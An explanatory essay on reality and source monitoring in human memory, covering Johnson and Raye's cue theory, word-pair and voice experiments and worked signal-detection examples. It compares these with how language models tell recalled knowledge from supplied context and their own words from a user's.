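# Reality-monitoring cues in human memory and their possible analogues in language models

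## Telling where a memory came from, in people and in language models

Source monitoring is judging where a memory, a piece of knowledge or a belief came from. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what reached a person from outside, through the senses or someone else's words, from what the person's own mind produced. For example, someone on the way to the station may wonder whether they locked the front door or only thought of locking it, and must work out the answer from the memory alone. If they instead know that somebody told them about the door but cannot recall whether it was the flatmate or the neighbour, working out who it was is source monitoring but not reality monitoring, since both possible sources are outside the person.

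Language models raise a comparable problem. Their output draws partly on their training and partly on what a user has just given them, and material from the two sources can look the same. A major limit of the comparison is that a person judges a memory after the event is over, whereas a model can usually still read the text a user gave it.

### The judgement in people

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in the early 1980s, and in 1993 Johnson and two co-authors made it part of a broader account, the source monitoring framework. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell give the example of deciding whether one has taken one's medicine or only thought about taking it. People make minor mistakes, such as telling a joke to the person they heard it from, and serious ones, such as mistaking a dream of childhood abuse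 for a memory of a real event.

Writers differ on what counts as reality monitoring. *Investigating the roles of medial prefrontal and superior temporal cortex* classifies source monitoring by which sources a person must tell apart. Internal source monitoring distinguishes between two things the same person produced, such as a word spoken aloud and a word imagined, while external source monitoring distinguishes between two outside sources, such as two speakers. On a strict reading, the locked door would count as internal source monitoring, because the person did both the locking and the thinking about it. Most writers use "reality monitoring" more loosely. In an interview for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017), Jon Simons, a memory researcher at Cambridge, defines it as distinguishing real from imagined events, which covers the locked door because actually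 locking it is a real event. The looser sense is more useful here.

The framework's central claim is that a memory carries no label naming its source. People infer the source from the memory's qualities (roughly, how much sensory detail, detail of time and place, and trace of mental effort it holds) and from what they expect real and imagined events to be like. Johnson and Mitchell add that the same process produces both right and wrong attributions, so an error doesn't imply that a separate faculty has failed.

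People can mistake a thought for an event, as when someone remembers sending a message they only meant to send. They can also mistake an idea they met elsewhere for their own, which is called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. Simons mentions the accusations against Helen Keller and George Harrison as cases that people have explained this way. Johnson's column *Reality Monitoring* extends judgements about source beyond memories of events to the origin of knowledge and beliefs. This matters for the comparison with models, since most of what a model holds is closer to general knowledge than to memory of an event.

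Researchers nearly always study reality monitoring through memory because, as *Modulating medial prefrontal cortex activity using real-time fMRI neurofeedback* notes, it is hard to test whether people can tell perception from imagination while the experience is still going on. The standard method has a study phase and a test phase. For example, *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) used familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". On some trials participants saw or heard both words, and on others they got only the first and had to come up with the second. Later they were given the first word again and had to say whether its partner had been perceived or imagined, or was new. The experimenter knows the true source of every item, and tests on language models borrow this feature.

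### How a language model holds information

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. Software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a likely token, adding it to the end of the text, and running the calculation again.

The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model better predicts the next words in an enormous body of text. Ordinary use after training does not change them. The weights also come to encode facts during training. For example, "the capital of France is" is usually followed by "Paris", and a model that predicts text well will have learned this. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes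 such factual recall as a side effect of learning to predict text.

A language model predicts the next token by passing text through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has 48. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the list, partly by drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. For the word "bank", the early lists might be much the same in any sentence, while the later ones differ according to whether "river" or "savings" came before. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's list for the final token. Hidden states are the closest thing a model has to an activated memory, because they exist only while the model is running and reflect both its weights and the text it is processing.

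The context window is the text that a model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. For many of Anthropic's 2026 models, the limit is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the tutorial's estimate.

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how the software joins the messages and inserts control tokens that mark each one's role, with "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for standing instructions. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message. A developer can also write the first words of the assistant's turn and have the model continue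 from there, a technique called prefilling. The "assistant" label therefore marks a position in the sequence, and is usually good evidence, but not a guarantee, that the model wrote the words there.

### What stays readable and what was never labelled

When a language model is asked who supplied a piece of information in its context window, the original text is available to it. If a user gave a date ten messages ago, the date is still in the sequence, with a role marker in front of it. The model can answer wrongly even so, because a long text is easy to misread and Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. But in that case it has failed to use evidence that was available, whereas a person with a faded memory may have no evidence left to use.

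A language model is less able than a person to tell where it learned something stored in its weights. All training documents adjust the same weights, and training does not record which document contributed what. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has probably forgotten where they learned it, but they learned it on some occasion that they could have remembered. A model can name a textbook as the source of a fact, but it generates that name from the same weights as the fact, so the name needs checking just as much.

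In ordinary use, a chat model's situation most resembles human remembering after a long conversation has been summarized. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, many products have the model write a summary that replaces the original, a process Anthropic calls compaction. A user's claim and the model's own guess may then appear in the same paragraph, and their sources are preserved only if the summary includes them.

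### Recalled and supplied content

A language model can use recalled content, which it produces from its weights, and supplied content, which it gets from the prompt. Researchers mostly call these parametric and contextual knowledge. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) illustrates parametric knowledge with the question of what the capital of the United States is, which a model can answer without a document. If the question is what date a pasted paragraph gives for a meeting, the model can only get the answer from the paragraph.

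It is easy to tell whether a model's answer came from the prompt or from its weights when the two disagree. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) therefore puts a statement in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training, then asks about the same subject. If the prompt says that the capital of the United States is Chicago, an answer of "Chicago" follows the prompt and an answer of "Washington" follows the weights. Parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training, can be false. If a model had learned that Paris is the capital of Italy, that would still count as its parametric knowledge.

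The source of an answer is hard to identify when the prompt and the model's training data agree, which is common in practice. Many products use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the best matches into the prompt for the model to base its answer on. If the same document was in the training data, the model can produce the right sentence without relying on the pasted copy. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named their paper *The Attribution Blind Spot* after this situation, in which both sources lead to the same words and inspecting the output cannot reveal which one the model used. Researchers therefore have no direct way to establish where a given sentence came from. Yu and colleagues instead use a proxy, whether the document was in the training data, and note that this makes recall possible but doesn't show that it happened.

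The parallel with human memory is looser than the shared terms make it seem. What a language model recalls is "internal" only in relation to the present conversation, since it came from other people's text, read during training. A model that relies on recall is more like a student who answers an open-book exam from memory, with the book open at the right page, than a person who imagined a locked door.

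### The model's own words and someone else's

Telling one's own output from another's text is the distinction closest to the laboratory task. It is also the closest to what *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* calls self-monitoring, the ability to tell one's own actions and thoughts from those of others. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) use almost the same word-pair design to test models. On some trials the prompt contains both words and the model repeats the second. On others it contains only the first, and the model supplies a partner. The model must then classify the second word as external or internal. The practical concern behind the study is that a model that attributes its own earlier mistake to the user will treat the mistake as given.

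What the test measures depends on where the word is when the question comes. In the study's first experiment, the model's own word was still close by in the context window, and Ranjan and colleagues point out that a correct answer needed only retrieval. Their second experiment put a block of other pairs between the word and the question, but the word was still in the context window, further back and surrounded by similar items.

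This distinction is also separate from the one between recalled and supplied content. A sentence that a model wrote three turns ago may have come entirely from its weights, but it is now text in the context window, and the model reads it as it reads the user's messages, apart from the role marker. Role markers and how likely the model was to write the words are two possible clues to who wrote them, and these clues can conflict when words are prefilled. A judgement based on role markers will attribute prefilled words to the model, while one based on likelihood might not.

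### Input received and input presupposed

The question "What does this chest X-ray show?" presupposes an X-ray, but the upload may have failed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the title word for an answer that describes an image the model was never given, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. They distinguish mirages, where the model invents the evidence itself, from hallucinations in the usual sense, where it invents a detail within an otherwise sound task, such as a false citation in a real essay.

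*Mirage Probes* (2026) puts the comparison in symbols. For a model M, an image x and a question q, take the two responses

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q),

where ∅ stands for no image. An image-grounded answer in r_∅ is a mirage that anyone can detect. The same thing can happen with the image present, if the model's answer in fact rests on the wording of the question, and then the output alone does not reveal it; the paper has to estimate such cases by comparing the two responses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds two further conditions, a blank image and a genuine image of the right kind that is not the one in question. The last is the hardest to catch, since a scan of the wrong patient still looks like a scan.

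People also fill gaps with what they expect. Johnson and Mitchell cite visitors to an office who later remembered books that were not there. Those visitors had been in an office, but a model that describes a missing X-ray has received no image at all, and this can be checked in its input when it answers.

### Probes, AUC and d′

Three measuring tools recur in the research on these distinctions. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. They collect hidden states from cases where they know the right answer, fit the classifier to some of them, and test it on the rest. Most probes multiply each number in the hidden state by a fitted coefficient and add up the results. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, (3, 1), and coefficients of 0.5 and −1, the score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If scores above zero mean "supplied", the probe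 classifies the case as supplied. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it takes a different kind of experiment.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well such scores rank the cases, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three supplied cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two recalled cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the supplied case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores distinguish the two kinds of case but tend to rank them in the wrong order.

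d′ (said "d-prime") comes from signal detection theory and is the older tool in research on people. It separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from any general leaning towards one answer. Let H be the share of perceived items that a person calls perceived, and F the share of imagined items that the person also calls perceived. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With H at 84% and F at 16%, d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone with H at 98% and F at 50% also has a d′ of about 2, although they get only 74% of the items right against the other person's 84%, when there are as many imagined items as perceived ones. They discriminate equally well and simply say "perceived" more readily, which is called an externalising bias. The two measures can be put on one scale if the evidence for each kind of item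 follows a bell curve of the same width: a d′ of 2 then corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92.

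## Johnson and Raye's theory of the cues

Before Johnson worked on reality monitoring, she and John Bransford studied how people add to what they hear. In one of their stories, a spy throws a secret document into the fireplace. Listeners were later likely to claim they had heard that the spy burned the document, although the story never mentions burning and there may have been no fire. In her column, Johnson recalls that something about this work bothered her. If people construct their memories, something must normally stop them from constructing whatever they like. She and Carol Raye proposed an explanation in their 1981 *Psychological Review* article "Reality Monitoring".

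A listener who pictures the document in flames may later remember both the sentence and the picture. Johnson and Raye wanted to know what features of the two memories the listener could use to identify the one that came from the story.

### What a memory contains

Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) restate the 1981 theory in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* and list the characteristics that people evaluate: sensory information, contextual information, semantic detail and information about cognitive operations.

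Suppose a woman remembers her neighbour telling her that the water will be off on Tuesday. The sound of his voice and the colour of his jacket are perceptual detail. The contextual detail is that they were on the stairs in the morning and she was carrying shopping. The semantic detail is what he told her, that the water will be off on Tuesday and perhaps why. Cognitive operations are the traces of her own mental work. If she had noticed low water pressure, wondered about the pipes and concluded that somebody would have to shut off the supply, the memory might include some of that reasoning.

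Memories of perceived events have, on average, more perceptual and contextual detail than memories of imagined ones, while self-produced memories contain more traces of cognitive operations. People sometimes mention these cues when they explain why they judged a memory to be real or imagined. Simons, Garrison and Johnson, in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, quote one person who remembered "what the dentist's office looked like" and took the event to be real. Another remembered having "a very specific reason for making the association", which suggested that the memory came from a thought.

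These differences hold only on average. A dull phone call can leave almost no perceptual detail, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People can also describe in detail things that were never there. *Qualities of the Unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) cites a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna". Johnson and Raye expect such cases, because the two sorts of memory overlap and people who judge a memory's source by its contents will sometimes be wrong.

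Memories can differ in the character of their details as well as the amount. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a child whose brother has a low voice and whose imaginary playmate "speaks" in a high one. The child may remember both voices equally clearly and still tell from the pitch which of them spoke. If the playmate had a low voice too, the child would therefore confuse the two voices more often.

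### The case against a stored label

A simpler theory, called the tagging notion, is that the mind tags each memory as "external" or "internal" when it forms, and that people make errors when they lose the tag or fail to retrieve it. Johnson and colleagues object that such a tag is either available or not, so what an imagined event was like should not affect how often people make these errors. A word imagined in one's own voice would carry the same "internal" tag as a word imagined in someone else's.

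In their experiments, people confused imagined words with heard ones more often when they had imagined them in the speaker's voice. This counts against a simple tag that marks each memory as imagined or perceived. It doesn't rule out a mixed theory, in which some memories have a tag and people judge the rest by their contents. That theory also predicts more confusion between similar sources, but only for memories without a tag.

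### How the judgement proceeds

*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* defines source memory to include reviving information, evaluating it and attributing it to a source. The woman might see the neighbour's name on a letterbox and remember the remark about the water, along with some of its details. She then compares those details with what she expects of a remark she heard and of one she only imagined. If they fit a heard remark better, she concludes that he told her. She would usually do all this in a moment and without noticing.

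Garrison and colleagues describe the comparison as either a weighted combination of the features that come to mind or a match against similar earlier memories. In the first case, the woman weighs a clear voice as evidence that the memory is real and a trace of effort as evidence that it isn't. In the second, she finds that this memory resembles others that she knows to be real.

She can also reason about it. She might remember filling a bucket on Monday night, which would make sense only if somebody had warned her. She might also consider that the neighbour manages the building and would know about the water. Garrison and colleagues also mention physical evidence, such as a train ticket that supports a memory of a journey.

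Even a careful judgement can be wrong if the remembered features are poor. Simons and colleagues point out that the features available later depend on how well the person bound them together at the time, how often the memory has come back since, and which cue prompts it now. Features of other events can also come to mind and become part of the memory. If the neighbour often stops to talk on the stairs, the woman may add the stairs to a conversation she only imagined.

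### What the 1993 framework changed

In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the source monitoring framework in *Psychological Bulletin*, applying the 1981 principle to sources in general. Johnson and colleagues had already written in 1988 that the logic applied to any two sources, such as two speakers, something seen and something read, or an idea one had and an action one carried out. A person who remembers how a news story sounded but has no picture of it may conclude that it came from the radio.

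The framework also has a broader list of cues, including a memory's emotional qualities. Someone may remember feeling embarrassed during a conversation and take that as a sign that it really happened. Semantic detail was already on the 1981 list, but it matters more when there are many possible sources, because people know what different sources tend to say. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of attributing a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. A person can make this inference without any memory of having read the statement, and it misleads when the expectation is wrong.

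The 1993 framework distinguishes heuristic from systematic judgement. Heuristic judgement quickly compares a memory's qualities with expectations. Systematic judgement is slower and more deliberate, and involves retrieving further memories and reasoning about them. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe a person who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. The person would judge heuristically that the conversation happened, then correct this through systematic judgement.

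People also set criteria for how much evidence they require before they accept a memory as real. Johnson and Mitchell write that people mostly rely on heuristic judgement and turn to systematic judgement when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone telling a story at dinner may accept a first impression that a witness in court would have reason to check. People make more errors when they use laxer criteria, have little time or must attend to something else. In her column, Johnson applies the same idea to institutions such as newspapers and courts, which decide what counts as evidence and how many errors they will accept.

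### A worked example with two cues

The theory is qualitative, so the numbers in this example are invented to show how the cues could combine. Suppose each memory has a score for perceptual detail, d, and a score for traces of mental effort, e. Perceived items average 2 for detail and 0.5 for effort, and imagined items average 1 for detail and 1.5 for effort. Within each source, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, so knowing one does not help predict the other.

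A judge who knows these averages can calculate the log-odds that an item was perceived. This is the natural logarithm of the odds, so that 0 means the two sources are equally likely, positive numbers favour "perceived" and negative ones favour "imagined". If half of all items are perceived, then

log-odds = ½[(d − 1)² − (d − 2)²] + ½[(e − 1.5)² − (e − 0.5)²].

Each bracket compares how far the memory lies from the imagined average with how far it lies from the perceived average. Multiplying out gives

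log-odds = d − e − 0.5.

Garrison and colleagues give two descriptions, a match against typical profiles (the first formula) and a weighted combination of cues (the second). The two amount to the same calculation when the spreads are equal and the cues are independent.

An imagined item with a detail score of 2 and an effort score of 0.7 has log-odds of 2 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 that it was perceived. The judge will probably call it perceived and be wrong, despite calculating correctly. If the effort score were 1.5, the log-odds would fall to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

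Each cue alone gives a d′ of 1, because the averages are one standard deviation apart. The combined d′ of independent cues is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, so both together give √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. With equal numbers of perceived and imagined items, a judge using one cue would be right about 69% of the time, and a judge using both about 76%.

The d′ for the two cues together depends on how they are correlated within each source. If memories with more detail also tended to hold more effort, with a correlation of 0.5, the d′ would rise to 2, since high detail with little effort would then be an unusual and more informative combination. With a correlation of −0.5, the d′ would fall to about 1.15.

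The answer also depends on the judge's prior, which is how likely the judge thinks each source is before looking at the memory. To include it, the judge adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the log-odds from the cues. If only one item in four was perceived, the prior odds are 1 to 3 and their logarithm is about −1.1. The item with log-odds of 0.8 then drops to −0.3, a probability of 0.43, so the judge now calls the same memory imagined.

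| Memory | Detail | Effort | Probability "perceived" if 1 in 4 items were perceived | If 1 in 2 | If 3 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical perceived item | 2 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Imagined item with little trace of effort | 2 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Imagined item with more trace of effort | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Typical imagined item | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

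In the example, the prior shifts every judgement, including those with good evidence, but people may not use priors this way. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes research suggesting that people rely on general expectations, or on how often each source occurred, only when they cannot remember the source. That conclusion depends on a statistical model that treats remembering a source and guessing it as separate processes.

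### The errors the theory predicts

The example also shows what happens when imagining becomes more like perceiving. With the original averages and equal numbers of perceived and imagined items, a judge who says "perceived" whenever the log-odds are above 0 will misjudge about 24% of imagined items. Now suppose people imagine some items so vividly that their detail averages 2, as it does for perceived items, and the judge keeps the same rule. The average log-odds for these items are 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the judge will call half of them perceived. The error rate for perceived items stays at 24%.

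Vivid imagining should therefore mainly lead people to mistake imagined events for perceived ones. Johnson and colleagues found this pattern with words imagined in the speaker's voice, and *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences* reports it for fruit that people imagined tasting in rich sensory detail.

Effortless imagining has the same effect. If an image comes to mind easily enough to average 0.5 for effort, while its detail stays at 1, the average log-odds are again 0. Someone who deliberately invents an excuse may remember working on it, but someone who pictures a scene without effort while listening to a story has little evidence of having supplied it. On this account, Johnson's listeners may have believed they had heard of the burning because they had inferred it without trying.

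A judge can partly correct for vivid imagining by changing the weights on the cues. The old rule gives a d′ of only 0.71 in the vivid case because it still counts detail, which no longer distinguishes the sources. A judge who realises this and uses effort alone raises d′ to 1, still below the original 1.41.

Weights can also explain why people tend to attribute a vague memory to someone else. Suppose an item scores 0 on both cues, as might happen with a word that a person has never met but wrongly thinks is familiar. The formula gives log-odds of −0.5, which leans slightly towards "imagined". But the person may believe that they would surely remember producing the word themselves. If they double the weight on effort, the log-odds become (0 − 1.5) + 2(1 − 0) = 0.5, which leans towards "perceived". Garrison and colleagues call this externalising bias the "it had to be you" effect and attribute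 it to that belief, which leads people to take the absence of remembered effort as evidence that the item came from outside. They also suggest that the bias can arise when people accept a small amount of perceptual detail as enough evidence that they perceived an item.

Changing the criterion, unlike changing the weights, would leave d′ at 1.41 in the original example. If calling an imagined event real is three times as bad as the opposite mistake, the judge should say "perceived" only when the odds are better than 3 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.1. The judge would then accept about 7% of imagined items instead of 24%, but only 47% of perceived items instead of 76%. Asking a witness to be more careful could likewise reduce false memories without improving the witness's ability to tell the sources apart. To improve that, the witness would need more evidence, for example by recalling where Frank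 was that day.

The theory also predicts that people should often find it harder to tell two outside sources apart than to tell an outside source from themselves. If two colleagues each made a remark at a meeting, the listener has no trace of the effort of producing either one, and must rely on voices, places and opinions that may be alike. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had already found that people could tell their own words from another person's more easily than they could tell two other speakers' words apart.

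### Objection: the differences have no sizes

The 1981 theory gives the direction of the average differences but not their size. It does not require the gaps to be one unit, as they are in the worked example, or even to be equal.

Because the theory does not specify how large the cue differences between sources are, and people can adjust the weights and criteria they use, it risks explaining any result after the fact. If people confuse two sources, researchers can always conclude that the sources must have been similar.

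One reply is that experimenters can set the similarity in advance. Johnson and colleagues had some people imagine words in the speaker's voice and others in a different voice, and predicted that the first group would make more errors. They could predict this without knowing how much perceptual detail a heard word leaves in memory. The opposite result would have counted against the theory.

Researchers have also tried to measure these qualities directly, by asking people to rate their memories on questionnaires or to say whether they remember an event or merely know that it happened. Johnson and Mitchell report that people on average rate false memories as having less perceptual detail than true ones, which supports the predicted direction of the difference. But a person who has already decided that an event was real may rate the memory as more vivid for that reason, so the rating may result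 from the judgement it is meant to explain.

### Objection: familiarity without comparison

Another objection is that people may judge where a memory came from without examining its details. Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Becoming Famous Overnight*, had people read names of people who were not famous. Readers mistakenly judged some of these names to be famous when tested a day later, but not when tested immediately.

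According to the misattributed-familiarity account, a name read the day before feels familiar, and the reader takes the feeling as a sign of fame. Someone who recollects that the name was on the list can discount the feeling, so the error appears only after memory of the list has faded. The reader doesn't need to store typical profiles or weigh detail against effort. Applied to reality monitoring, the account implies that a person who has rehearsed a conversation many times in their head could come to believe it took place just because it feels familiar.

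Defenders of the framework can reply that this is a heuristic judgement, based on a quality of the memory, its familiarity, and on the reader's expectation that familiar names belong to famous people. The effect of the delay also fits, since a reader who still remembers contextual detail about the list can name the right source, while one who has lost it relies on a cruder cue. Johnson treats Jacoby's work as related research. Jacoby and Colleen Kelley, who also co-wrote the fame study, distinguish automatic from controlled remembering, and Johnson and Mitchell count this among the distinctions similar to their own.

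Counting familiarity as one more cue lets the framework explain the fame result but makes it harder to refute, because almost any feeling that accompanies a memory could then be a cue.

Familiarity alone is poorly suited to reality monitoring. It helps people tell old items from new ones, but someone who locked the door and someone who only imagined locking it may both find the event familiar. In the worked example, a cue with the same average for both sources adds nothing to the log-odds. Familiarity could separate the sources only if one of them left consistently stronger memories, and some researchers propose overall strength as a rival cue.

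Johnson and colleagues' results also suggest that people do not rely on familiarity alone to tell heard words from imagined ones. Their groups recognised old words about equally well, at around 80% correct, but differed in how well they identified the source. If familiarity were the only cue, they should have identified the sources about equally well too. Each group had only seven to nine people, so the match in recognition is only approximate. But the confusion rose with the similarity of the voices, which a general feeling of familiarity would not explain.

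## Experiments on the cues people use

Ratings can show that memories of real and imagined events differ, but to find out whether people use that difference to judge where a memory came from, experimenters have to change one quality of the memories and see whether people's mistakes change too. Psychologists have done this most convincingly for perceptual detail and less cleanly for mental effort. The evidence on contextual detail is mostly ratings.

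### Rating real and imagined events

In 1988, Johnson, Mary Ann Foley, Aurora Suengas and Raye asked people to remember real events from their lives and events they had only imagined. People rated each memory on the Memory Characteristics Questionnaire, whose 39 items cover qualities such as visual detail, setting, time and accompanying feelings. On average, real events got higher ratings for perceptual and contextual detail.

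The researchers also asked people how they knew whether an event had happened. For real events, people tended to point to details of the memory or to related memories. For imagined events, they more often reasoned about whether such a thing could have happened.

People in this study knew which events were real before they filled in the questionnaire, and that knowledge may have raised the ratings of real events. The two sets of events also differed in subject matter, and a dull errand and an exciting fantasy would probably get different ratings even if both had taken place. The explanations are some evidence that people use these cues, but people can give a sensible reason for a judgement they made in another way. This matters most for contextual detail, because the experiments that changed people's memories directly mostly varied sounds, appearances and ease of imagining, and did not vary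 time or place.

### Imagining in another person's voice

In their voice experiments, Johnson and colleagues changed the memories themselves. In the first, 24 students heard an assistant, Kathy, say some words and imagined others. The experimenter might say "Kathy, say bird", and after Kathy said it, ask the student to imagine the word "tree". Eight students imagined the words in their own voice, seven in Kathy's, and nine in the voice of a second assistant whom they had heard read a short paragraph. After about three minutes of conversation, the experimenter gave them a surprise memory test, in which they had to say whether they had heard each word, imagined it, or neither.

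| Voice in which students imagined words | Imagined words called "heard" | Heard words called "imagined" | New words called "heard" | New words called "imagined" | Recognised words given the right source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 12% | 7% | 15% | 2% | 89% |
| Second assistant's | 17% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 78% |
| Speaker's | 44% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 62% |

The most informative comparison is between the students who imagined the second assistant's voice and those who imagined the speaker's. Both groups imagined a voice that was new to them, so the amount of imagined sound and the effort were probably similar. The main difference was whether the imagined voice matched the one they heard. Students who imagined the speaker's voice identified the source correctly less often, and the difference was statistically significant despite the small sample. The difference between students who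 imagined their own voice and those who imagined the second assistant's fell just short of significance.

Almost all the extra mistakes were imagined words that students took for heard ones, as the theory predicts when imagining becomes more like perceiving. Students who imagined in the speaker's voice misjudged more than half of the imagined words that they recognised. The ability to discriminate also fell, so a general shift towards answering "heard" would not explain this. For words that students recognised as old, the group averages give a d′ of about 2.5 for those who used their own voice, 1.6 for the second assistant's and 0.8 for the speaker's. These values are rough because they come from the averages of very small groups.

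In the second experiment, 15 women who took part as a favour to one of the researchers each heard nine words in the voice of a woman called Carol, imagined nine in their own voice and imagined nine in Carol's. They heard Carol only on tape, because the researchers wanted to know whether people would also confuse thoughts with the words of someone they could not see, as might happen after a phone call. The women said they had heard 35% of the words they had imagined in Carol's voice, against 18% of those they had imagined in their own. Because the same women did both, the result cannot be due to a chance difference between groups of people.

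The two experiments together are good evidence that people use perceptual detail. Johnson and colleagues also summarise an earlier study that suggested the same thing. In 1979 Johnson, Raye and two others asked people to estimate how often they had seen pictures of familiar objects. The more often people had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, and good imagers had more trouble than poor ones telling what they had seen from what they had imagined. But good imagers may differ from poor ones in other ways, which is a reason to prefer experiments that tell everyone how to imagine.

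### Detail borrowed from other memories

The perceptual detail that misleads someone can also come from a different event. Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* reports three studies in which people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it looked like something they really had seen. For example, someone who imagined an orange would be more likely to remember seeing one if they had been shown a ball than if they had been shown a chair. Seeing an object related in meaning had the same effect. Errors also increased with the number of similar objects people had seen.

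This is a problem for any theory in which people judge a memory only by what the original event left behind. A person may have imagined the orange only faintly, and the roundness and colour that make it seem real may come from the ball. It is also a reason to distrust vividness ratings, because people who rate the orange as vivid may be rating detail from the ball.

### When imagining comes easily

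Mental effort is harder to vary on its own than a voice, because an image that comes easily is often also a better image. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, tried to get round this by rotating the same drawings. They showed only half of each drawing, an unfamiliar symmetrical geometric outline. In a first experiment, 24 students imagined the missing halves and rated the difficulty from 1 to 5. The students found this easier when the two halves were left and right (an average of 1.86) than when they were top and bottom (2.50).

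In the main experiment, other students looked at eight whole shapes and eight half shapes for five seconds each and rated how complex they were. Some imagined each half shape as complete before rating it, while a control group rated the half as it stood. All the students then saw only whole shapes and had to say whether they had earlier seen each one whole, seen half of it or not seen it.

Imagining the missing half made students worse at remembering what they had been shown, but only for the left-right shapes, which were easy to complete. With the top-bottom shapes, students who had imagined the missing half did as well as the control group. All the groups recognised the shapes about equally well, so the easy completions affected memory for the source but not for the shapes themselves.

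Finke and colleagues had expected imagining to do some harm in both cases. They suggest that an image harms memory because it resembles a seen shape, and that remembering the work of forming it helps because it reminds the person that only half the shape was there. With the harder shapes, these two effects may have cancelled out. On this account, an easy completion leaves the person with the image and little memory of having made it.

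But the students may also have formed more detailed images of the left-right shapes, as Finke and colleagues acknowledge, and then perceptual detail rather than effort could explain the result. The paper also reports 96 participants, but its analysis has the degrees of freedom of 192 independent scores. If each person contributed two scores, the test overstated the strength of the evidence, and even so the crucial result was significant only at the 5% level.

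Finke and colleagues also describe three earlier findings that fit the effort account:

- In a study by Francis Durso and Johnson, people answered questions such as what a knife is used for. They were more likely to remember the images that came to mind along the way as pictures than images that they had formed on purpose.
- Johnson, Tracey Kahan and Raye found that people had more trouble identifying the source of their real dreams than of dreams they made up. People don't remember working on a real dream, although it may also have been more vivid than an invented one.
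- People identified the source correctly about 95% of the time in a study that used line drawings of common objects, but only 56% of the time in one that used letters of the alphabet. Letters are easy to picture, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

In several kinds of task, therefore, people make more errors when imagining is easier. None of these studies varied effort while holding image quality constant, so the evidence that people use traces of effort is weaker than the evidence that they use perceptual detail.

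### Seeing or hearing, thinking or speaking

The word-pair experiment by Garrison and colleagues varied both kinds of cue in a larger group of 45 participants aged 18 to 35, using 288 familiar word pairs. The pairs appeared on a screen in some blocks and came through headphones in others. Participants were given the second word of some pairs and had to think of it for others. In both cases, they said the completed pair either aloud or silently to themselves.

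Inner speech resembles heard speech more than it resembles print, so the researchers expected people to confuse their own words with words from the headphones more often than with words from the screen. As expected, participants identified the source of imagined words less accurately in the listening blocks than in the reading blocks, by about 1.1 standard deviations. Their accuracy for perceived words did not differ significantly between reading and listening. Participants recognised the words they had imagined in the listening blocks at least as well as the ones they had heard, so forgetting does not explain the lower accuracy. The result supports the findings of the voice experiments, using a different manipulation and more people.

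Participants judged the source of words more accurately when they had spoken them aloud than when they had thought them. Hearing their own voice should not have helped them tell perceived words from imagined ones, because they spoke both kinds. Garrison and colleagues suggest that planning to say a word one has just thought of takes more effort than planning to repeat a word one has just been given. If so, speaking would widen the difference in effort between the two kinds of word. The researchers did not measure planning, so this explanation is a guess.

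The advantage of speaking was about the same whether participants read or listened. Garrison and colleagues conclude that perceptual detail and traces of effort contribute independently, as in the worked example with two cues. However, an experiment with 45 people can miss a modest interaction, so independence is the simpler interpretation but isn't established.

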